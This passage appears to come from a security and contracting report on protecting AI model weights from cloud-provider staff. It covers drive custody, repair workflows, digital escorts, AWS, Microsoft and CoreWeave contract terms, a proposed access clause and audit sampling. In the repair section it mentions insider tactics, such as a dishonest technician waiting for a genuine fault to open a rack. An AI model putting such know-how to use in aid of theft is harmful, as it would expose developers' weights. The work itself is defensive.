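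AI companies seem to limit outgoing data. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) assumed, based on companies' public statements, that a typical leading developer has such limits. In the draft SL5 standard, the limit is physical, so it would hold even if an attacker took over the software. For larger transfers, someone would have to carry the data out on encrypted drives.

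### Equipment that leaves the building

Network limits do not apply to data that a technician carries out of the building on a drive in a pocket. Moving 2 terabytes this way in ten minutes is equivalent to sending it at about 27 gigabits per second.

Encryption is still the main defense, but providers also track equipment. According to an older DataCenterNews account, Google has said that it tracks each drive from when it is first installed in a machine until the company has verified that it is erased or destroyed. Tracking lets a provider notice that a drive is missing and find out who last had it, but on its own it would not reveal that someone had copied a drive and put it back.

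Destroying a drive protects its data against mistakes that are discovered later. If a key leaks in 2028, it exposes the data on every surviving drive it unlocks, including one that has been in a warehouse for two years, but not the data on a drive that the provider shredded in 2026.

### Repairing a failed AI server

Suppose one of the AI chips fails in a server running a developer's model. The server has no operator login and uses confidential computing, and the developer holds the key to the stored weights. Few servers today have all the controls in the table, so this example is a well-protected case.

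| Step | Controls that apply | Whom the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software moves the model's work to another server and shuts this one down | No person needs access; memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off | The engineers who wrote and reviewed the software |
| An engineer diagnoses the fault remotely | Restricted commands, a colleague's approval, a log | The colleague who approves the riskier commands |
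| A technician opens the rack | Permission tied to this repair and a time limit, cameras, tamper alarms | Whoever confirmed that the repair is real, and the staff who answer the alarms |
| The technician replaces the failed part | Encrypted drives, a record of serial numbers | The technician, and anyone sent to watch |
| The server restarts and asks for the key | Firmware checks, attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever approved the software |
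| The old part leaves the building | Custody records, erasure or destruction | The person who confirms that the part was destroyed |

The remote diagnosis is fairly safe here because the engineer can't reach the weights. It would be riskier on an ordinary server, where the engineer might open a crash file that contains weights or keys. Google disables crash files for its most sensitive services, even though this makes faults harder to diagnose.

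The danger is greater once the technician reaches the rack, because the neighboring servers may still be running the model. Google says it removes or disables exposed ports and puts some racks in locked enclosures, which it opens only for a limited time and only to people with a valid reason to be there. If sensors detect that someone has opened both a rack door and a server's case, the machines can stop sensitive programs, wipe their data and cut the rack off from the network.

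A real repair can set off the same sensors as an attack. Google presumably needs a way to mark a repair as expected, or every failed part would disrupt a whole rack. A dishonest technician would therefore do best to wait for a genuine fault, or to get a colleague to report a false one. Shutting down the neighboring servers during every repair would be safer but would take expensive machines out of use.

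If the technician can't fix the fault, the hardware maker may send a specialist. The provider can assign an escort, but an escort who doesn't know the hardware is in much the same position as a digital escort pasting in a script. They can stop the visitor from pocketing a drive but would probably not notice an altered circuit board.

Attestation is the last check before the weights return to the server. It should detect changed software and, on some machines, a part whose origin can't be verified. It may not detect tampering with a genuine part, because the chip's signature can still be valid. In that case, the developer relies on the technician's honesty and on whoever watched the repair.

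## Which personnel controls do providers accept in contracts, and how can a customer check them?

Cloud providers have agreed in published contracts to background checks and limits on where staff work, and have given two large AI developers a veto over subcontractors. The public parts of these contracts do not entitle the customer to a list of the people who can reach its machines, or make clear whether an engineer who tells someone else what to type counts as having access. A customer that wants such a list or a clear definition of access has to negotiate for it, preferably before signing.

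### What providers told reporters

In July 2025, Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record for ProPublica's first report on digital escorts. They and Oracle answered a week later, after Microsoft had taken its engineers in China off the Defense Department's cloud. Amazon and Oracle ruled out using staff in China for federal customers, and Google ruled out digital escorts.

Other customers can learn little from these statements. Amazon's statement covered only one country and one kind of customer, so an AI company renting ordinary Amazon servers learned nothing about who maintains them. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether the engineers who replaced its teams in China would also work outside the United States, or whether it would keep using escorts. Microsoft later said it was committed to the Defense Department's new requirements, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech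 vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

All of these companies could change their practices without telling anyone, because a statement to a reporter is not a contract term.

### Background checks, subcontractors and audits

The *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Addendum* (AWS, 2025), a contract published by Amazon's cloud business, goes into much more detail. It is for customers of a separate cloud that AWS runs inside the European Union. Its annexes on data processing and security contain the kind of terms common in commercial cloud contracts.

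AWS promises to give each employee a background check that is "reasonable and appropriate" for the person's job and level of access. The check depends on what local law permits and which records the authorities will supply. AWS doesn't specify what it looks for or how often it repeats the check, so a customer can't tell whether an engineer who controls thousands of servers has had more than a criminal records search.

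The promise also covers only employees. AWS says it will place "appropriate" obligations on subcontractors, and it accepts responsibility if they cause it to break the contract. But it defines a subcontractor as an outside company that handles a material portion of the service, so a chip maker that sends someone to repair a server might not count.

AWS gives customers at least 30 days' notice, by updating a web page, before it lets a new outside company handle their personal data. A customer that objects can't veto the company, but it can end the contract, stop using the service concerned, or move its data to another EU region where AWS does not use that company. That region may be outside the sovereign cloud, so the customer might lose the staffing promises it chose that cloud for.

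AWS chooses and pays an outside auditor to check its security at least once a year, and customers can read the report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. A customer with a legal right to conduct its own audit agrees to use that right by instructing AWS to carry out this same audit. The customer can ask for something different and can end the contract if AWS refuses.

AWS's duties to announce new outside companies and to report security incidents apply to "Customer Data", which AWS defines in that annex as personal data. Model weights normally aren't personal data, so if someone stole only a developer's weights, AWS might have no duty under the annex to tell the developer. AI developers should therefore ask AWS to extend both duties to everything they store or run on its machines.

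### Amazon's European staff

AWS makes a much firmer promise about who runs its European cloud. It "represents and warrants" that only its European staff operate the services and the computing infrastructure, support customers, and control the technical systems. Each must work for an AWS company registered in the EU, be in the EU while doing the job, and be an EU resident or citizen.

This would rule out a workforce like Microsoft's escorts, who mostly worked for staffing companies. AWS also says that its European staff have the knowledge and experience to run the cloud independently, even without a connection to infrastructure outside the EU. If that is true, they don't need engineers outside the EU to tell them which commands to enter.

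However, AWS does not define "operate" or "access" in the addendum. Suppose an employee in Germany entered commands dictated by a colleague in India. AWS could argue that only the employee in Germany operated the system, much as Microsoft argued about its escorts. A customer could reply that AWS also promises that its personnel outside the EU have no access to customers' content and no technical means of getting it. That reply would be good if the colleague could see the content on a shared screen, but weaker if the colleague saw only a description of the fault.

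There is no evidence that people outside the EU direct the commands of AWS staff inside it, and AWS advertises "zero operational access" from outside the EU. A customer could remove the doubt by asking AWS to add a sentence to the contract prohibiting anyone outside the EU from directing those commands.

Amazon has announced that it is adding EU citizenship to its hiring requirements for the people who operate this cloud, and AWS says it is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens. But the contract does not require EU citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Dublin can do the work. Most customers should find this risk acceptable, since location determines whose police can detain the engineer. However, a customer that chose this cloud because of the citizenship announcement has no contractual guarantee that staff will be EU citizens.

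The staffing promise also covers only accounts in the European Sovereign Cloud, so a developer that runs its model both there and in Virginia gets the protection only for the European copy. The promise applies to the people who run the cloud and does not restrict where AWS's engineers write the software.

### Is Microsoft's Data Guardian another form of escorting?

Microsoft introduced Data Guardian in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*. Under Data Guardian, only staff who live in Europe will control remote access to the systems that hold European customers' data. They will approve any remote access by Microsoft engineers and monitor it in real time. Microsoft will record each session in a "tamper-evident ledger", a log designed to reveal any later changes.

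Engineers outside Europe can therefore still work on the systems. The European staff approve or deny their access and monitor what they do. This is a form of escorting, because someone who meets the location requirement supervises someone who doesn't.

Data Guardian improves on the Defense Department arrangement in some ways. Microsoft has told customers publicly that engineers outside Europe may need access, the kind of disclosure it left out of its security plan for the Pentagon. A record that nobody can secretly edit would also help investigators. Microsoft says Data Guardian will cover Azure, Microsoft 365 and its other commercial cloud services, so customers won't need to move to a separate cloud to get it.

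Data Guardian could still have the main weakness of the escort arrangement. Microsoft's descriptions of it specify where the supervisors live but not what they must know, and a supervisor who can't read a script is no better able to stop a malicious one than the escorts were.

In its 2015 patent application, Microsoft ranked a system in which screened staff approve specific operations well above one in which they watch a live session. The phrase "approved and monitored" could describe either system. A customer should ask whether the European supervisor approves each command or only the start of the session, who can see the screen, and how often supervisors have refused a request.

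Data Guardian was also slow to arrive. A copy of Microsoft's product page from May 2026 still appears to list it as "Coming soon". These commitments are statements of what Microsoft intends to offer until it puts them into a customer's contract.

### CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta

The best public evidence of what AI developers negotiate for themselves comes from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. It has filed two of its large customer contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, both with sections blacked out.

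OpenAI signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* in May 2025. OpenAI rents whole machines and runs its own software on them, while CoreWeave maintains the equipment and supplies technicians for physical repairs. CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and may not copy any part of OpenAI's systems for a third party. CoreWeave must also use staff with enough skill and experience for the work.

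CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval before subcontracting any "Core Aspect of the Services", except to its own affiliates, meaning companies under the same ownership. The names of the subcontractors that OpenAI had already approved are blacked out.

Meta signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* for its own computing in December 2023. Meta's veto is broader because it covers every subcontractor, with no exception for minor work. Meta can also cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has broken the agreement, or if CoreWeave won't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices, which gives CoreWeave a strong reason to answer a question about who its engineers are.

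With a subcontractor veto, the Defense Department would have learned about Insight Global and the other companies that employed Microsoft's escorts, but not about the engineers in China, because they worked for Microsoft.

The published text of the two contracts doesn't limit where CoreWeave's staff may work or require citizenship or background checks. The companies may still have agreed to such terms, most likely in each contract's exhibit on security standards, which CoreWeave didn't include in its filings. Competitors, regulators and other customers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has better protection against its provider's staff than an ordinary business does.

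Some secrecy is justified, since a thief could use a detailed account of CoreWeave's security. But publishing a sentence such as "all staff with access work in the United States" would help a thief very little, and would make it easier for other customers to ask for the same.

### Controls that providers have accepted

The table covers contracts, optional product features and public promises. A contract gives the customer the most protection, because the provider can't change it without the customer's agreement.

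| Control | Where a provider has accepted it | Known price or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Location limits | AWS, by contract, in its European Sovereign Cloud | Needs enough specialists in the region to cover every shift |
| Citizenship limits | Google, in a statement about sensitive US government systems; Amazon, as a hiring policy in Europe | US discrimination law restricts them for private customers |
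| Vetting | AWS, by contract, without a fixed standard | Local law limits which records an employer can check |
| Named access lists | No public example in these contracts | Staff privacy; a list of names would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach |
| Customer approval | Microsoft and Google, as optional features | Repairs wait for an answer; emergencies are exempt |
| Subcontractor veto | CoreWeave for Meta; CoreWeave for OpenAI, on core work only | Does not cover the provider's own foreign staff |
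| Logs | Google, as an optional feature with exceptions; Microsoft, as an announced feature in Europe | Detailed records may reveal security methods or other customers' business |
| Inspection | AWS, through its own auditor's report; CoreWeave, by letting OpenAI test its systems for weaknesses | A visitor could see other customers' equipment |
| Incident notice | AWS, for personal data; CoreWeave, for confidential information | CoreWeave blacked out its deadlines |
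| Termination | AWS and CoreWeave, under set conditions | The customer needs somewhere else to run its model |

A provider would probably object to sharing named lists and logs. A customer could meet the objection to named lists by accepting a number for each person instead of a name, and the provider's auditor could hold the key that links numbers to names.

Much stricter vetting exists only as a proposal, in the SL5 Task Force's draft, which no provider has publicly agreed to follow.

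Prices are mostly secret, but CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI includes a rule for pricing extra security. If OpenAI asks for stricter security than the agreed standards, CoreWeave treats the request as a new feature. It must provide the feature unless that is technically or commercially impracticable, and it may charge its cost plus a margin. By the earlier estimate, staffing one post around the clock with software developers on median pay would cost $559,000 a year. With an assumed 20% margin, the price would be about $671,000 a year, or about $67 million for a hundred posts.

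That is a lot for an ordinary business, but the wages of better-vetted staff are a small expense for the largest AI developers. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A hundred staffed posts would cost less than half a percent of that. Finding qualified people and persuading a provider to run part of its business differently for one customer are probably harder than paying the wages.

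### Why the terms have to come first

A developer has the most bargaining power just before it signs a large contract, when several providers may want its business. Afterward, it has usually promised to pay for years of computing and may have built its systems around one provider's chips.

Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract with a minimum payment of $2 billion a year. At the start of the second year, it discovers that engineers in a country it considers hostile are directing repairs. If the contract doesn't restrict where staff are located, the provider hasn't broken it, and the developer still owes $8 billion. The developer can ask the provider to move the work, but the provider has little reason to agree and can charge a high price if it does. If the contract did restrict location, the developer could demand that the provider fix the violation and end the contract if it didn't.

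Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic, for example, has committed to minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity unused. Anthropic owes the money only as the providers deliver the computing power. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. A fall in demand would therefore make it even harder for the company to pay for a move.

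Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A company may hesitate to accuse its provider of poor staff security when it also needs that provider's money.

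But the developer keeps some influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion and expects it to need more. Each new order gives Anthropic another chance to ask for better terms, which it can make apply to the machines it already rents.

A short notice period also helps. Either side can end the agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic could leave by paying about $3.75 billion during the notice period instead of nearly $45 billion over three years. But SpaceX can leave too, and 90 days is very little time to find that much computing power elsewhere.

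OpenAI's cost-plus rule also protects a customer that can't easily leave, because it stops CoreWeave from charging whatever OpenAI would pay to avoid moving. Meta's earlier contract is weaker on this point, because CoreWeave "may choose" whether to provide a new feature and the published terms contain no pricing formula.

Smaller developers can't expect to negotiate like OpenAI, so they depend more on standard terms and government rules. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the Defense Department's planned security framework for AI could become a de facto standard outside defense. If so, a small developer could ask for terms that its provider already gives the government.

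### A clause that would have exposed the escorts

Microsoft told the Defense Department that unscreened people received "escorted access", but not that some of them worked in China. A useful clause would require the provider to give the location without waiting for the right question. It could read:

1. A person has "Access" if they can read, copy or change the Customer's systems or data, or can physically reach the equipment that holds them. A person also has Access if they choose, write or dictate a command that someone else enters, or if they can see the session in which someone enters it.
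2. Before this agreement takes effect, and within ten days after each quarter ends, the Provider shall give the Customer a list of every job that involves Access. For each job, the Provider shall state the number of people, their employer, the countries they work from and the screening they have passed.
3. Nobody may have Access from a country that is not listed in Schedule A, even under supervision.
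4. Anyone who supervises another person's Access must be able to do the same work on the same system unaided, and may refuse any command.
5. For two years, the Provider shall keep a record of each session that shows who chose the commands, who entered them and where both people were. The record shall include the full text of every script. The Customer may inspect any record it selects.
6. These terms also cover the Provider's affiliates, subcontractors, staffing companies and visiting repair staff.
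7. The Provider shall report any violation to the Customer within 24 hours of discovering it.

The first two paragraphs would have been enough in Microsoft's case. The engineer in Shanghai who sent commands over Microsoft Teams would have had Access under the first, so Microsoft would have had to write "China" in the list required by the second. It would also have had to name Insight Global as the escorts' employer. The Defense Department could have checked the list against its existing citizenship rule.

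Microsoft could have lied, but a company takes a much greater legal risk by giving a false answer to a direct question than by leaving something out of a long document. Lying would also have involved more employees, because someone has to compile the list every quarter.

The third paragraph lists the countries the customer permits, not the ones it forbids. ProPublica reported that engineers in India and the European Union also maintained the Defense Department's cloud, and a clause that named only China would not have covered them. The paragraph also doesn't mention nationality, because a private customer in the United States can't freely use it as a test.

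A provider would probably accept the staff list in the second paragraph more readily than the ban in the third. Counting staff by country takes little effort, while replacing a team in India with one in Ohio could take a year. A customer with limited influence should therefore insist on the list first, then use it to decide whether a ban is worth paying for.

The clause does not resolve the problem of shared software, because an engineer in China can edit code for a provider's worldwide cloud without ever taking part in a session on the customer's machines. A ban on such work would affect every customer, and few AI developers could get one. A developer could more realistically ask the provider to list the countries where its staff write the hypervisor, firmware and management software, and to promise that someone in a permitted country reviews each change.

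### What to ask for every quarter

A contract term is only useful if the customer can find out when the provider breaks it. AWS already promises to review its staff's access privileges at least every quarter, so a quarterly report would partly reuse work that the provider has to do anyway. A customer should ask for:

- the list of jobs with access, with every change since the previous quarter;
- the complete list of repair tickets, from which the customer picks a sample to inspect;
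- for each ticket in the sample, the session record, the scripts, and badge or network records that show where the people were;
- every use of emergency access, with the reason for it and the name of whoever reviewed it afterward;
- proof that supervisors are qualified in the particular systems they supervised;
- the number of commands or sessions that supervisors refused or stopped;
- the date each departing worker left, and the date they lost their access;
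- serial numbers of the drives and AI chips that left the building, with proof of what happened to them.

The sample of repair tickets is the most important item, because it tests whether the list of jobs is true. The customer must choose the tickets at random, or the provider could pick ones that look good. If engineers in an undeclared country took part in 10% of repairs, a random sample of 25 tickets would have a 93% chance of including at least one of those repairs (1 − 0.9^25). If they took part in only 1%, the chance would fall to 22%, and the customer would need about 300 tickets to raise it to 95%. A small sample can uncover a routine practice such as digital escorting, but it will probably miss a rare exception.

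The customer also needs to know that the list of tickets is complete. OpenAI rents whole machines from CoreWeave and can keep its own record of when each one stops or restarts. If a machine went down for an hour and CoreWeave has no ticket for it, OpenAI should ask who worked on it and why.

The number of refusals takes judgment to interpret, because a team that refuses nothing in 1,000 sessions may be supervising excellent engineers or approving commands it doesn't understand. The customer can test this by arranging with the provider's security team for an engineer to send a harmless command that a qualified supervisor should reject. If the supervisor enters it, the customer learns more about the quality of supervision than a training certificate would show.

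These checks would take time for both the provider and the customer. A small customer might ask only for the list of jobs and ten tickets, but a company whose model could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks has good reason to ask for all the checks.

### Who should pay the auditor

A provider may refuse to show customers its session records because the records could reveal how its security works. An outside auditor can inspect them instead and report only what the customer needs to know. Under AWS's European terms, AWS chooses and pays the auditor, so customers have the same reason to doubt the auditor that critics had to doubt Kratos, the firm that assessed Microsoft's government cloud.

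The arrangement is practical because a provider with thousands of customers can't admit a different auditor for each one, and a single report is much cheaper for everyone.

A large AI developer could make an audit more independent by choosing and paying the auditor itself. The provider could reject a firm that works for its competitors but should have no say in the auditor's questions or conclusions. Developers that use the same data centers could share an auditor and split the cost.

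The auditor's instructions matter at least as much as who pays the auditor. An auditor who only checks that documents are accurate, which is how Kratos described its job, can approve a document that is accurate but vague. A developer should tell the auditor to pick a repair and find out who chose the commands and where that person was at the time.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lets OpenAI test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, including by trying to break in, and requires it to give CoreWeave the results. Such tests are a good way to find an unprotected server, but they won't reveal that a technician with legitimate credentials works for a company unknown to OpenAI.

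### What happens after a breach of contract

The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to cover the customer's loss, which works poorly for staffing violations. If an engineer repairs a firewall correctly but works from a country the contract forbids, there may be no measurable loss, so the customer could win its case and receive almost nothing. If the engineer copies a model's weights, the loss could be enormous, and payment would not undo the copying.

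CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI limits how much either company can owe the other and sets a separate limit for breaches of the security standards, but both amounts are blacked out. The limits don't apply to willful misconduct, gross negligence or a breach of confidentiality. If a CoreWeave technician sold OpenAI's weights, OpenAI would therefore want to treat the theft as a breach of confidentiality, which would also let it claim lost revenue. CoreWeave would have a strong incentive to call it a breach of the security standards, which would limit what it owed.

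Meta would find that argument harder to make. Under its contract, a breach of the privacy or security terms does not count as a breach of confidentiality. If poor security led to a theft, Meta's damages would therefore normally be capped and exclude lost profits, although a blacked-out sentence in the same paragraph of the contract could change this. If CoreWeave broke its promise not to materially weaken its security, Meta could only end the contract and recover prepaid fees.

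AWS's European addendum does not specify a payment if AWS breaks its promise about European staff. The customer would have to rely on its main agreement with AWS and on its ability to leave.

Customers can't easily pressure a provider by withholding payment, either. Both CoreWeave contracts prohibit the customer from deducting a claim against CoreWeave from the fees it owes. To end the contract over a violation, the customer must show that the breach is material and give CoreWeave a set number of days to correct it. That number is redacted in both contracts.

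Meta's right to cut off CoreWeave's access to its data is more useful than any of these remedies, because Meta can use it before a theft and without going to court. But Meta might have to stop its own work on those machines at the same time. A narrower right to have one person or team removed within hours would be easier to use.

A developer could add remedies to the contract that don't require proof of a loss. For a first violation, the provider could pay for an investigation and for moving the model to other machines. If the provider hid a violation or failed to correct it within 30 days, the developer could leave without paying the remaining minimum fees. Providers would resist this right to leave most strongly, because they build data centers with money borrowed against customers' commitments, and lenders want that income to be certain. Limiting the right to cases where the provider hid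 or didn't correct a violation would make it easier to accept, because an honest provider could avoid losing those fees by reporting the problem and fixing it in time.
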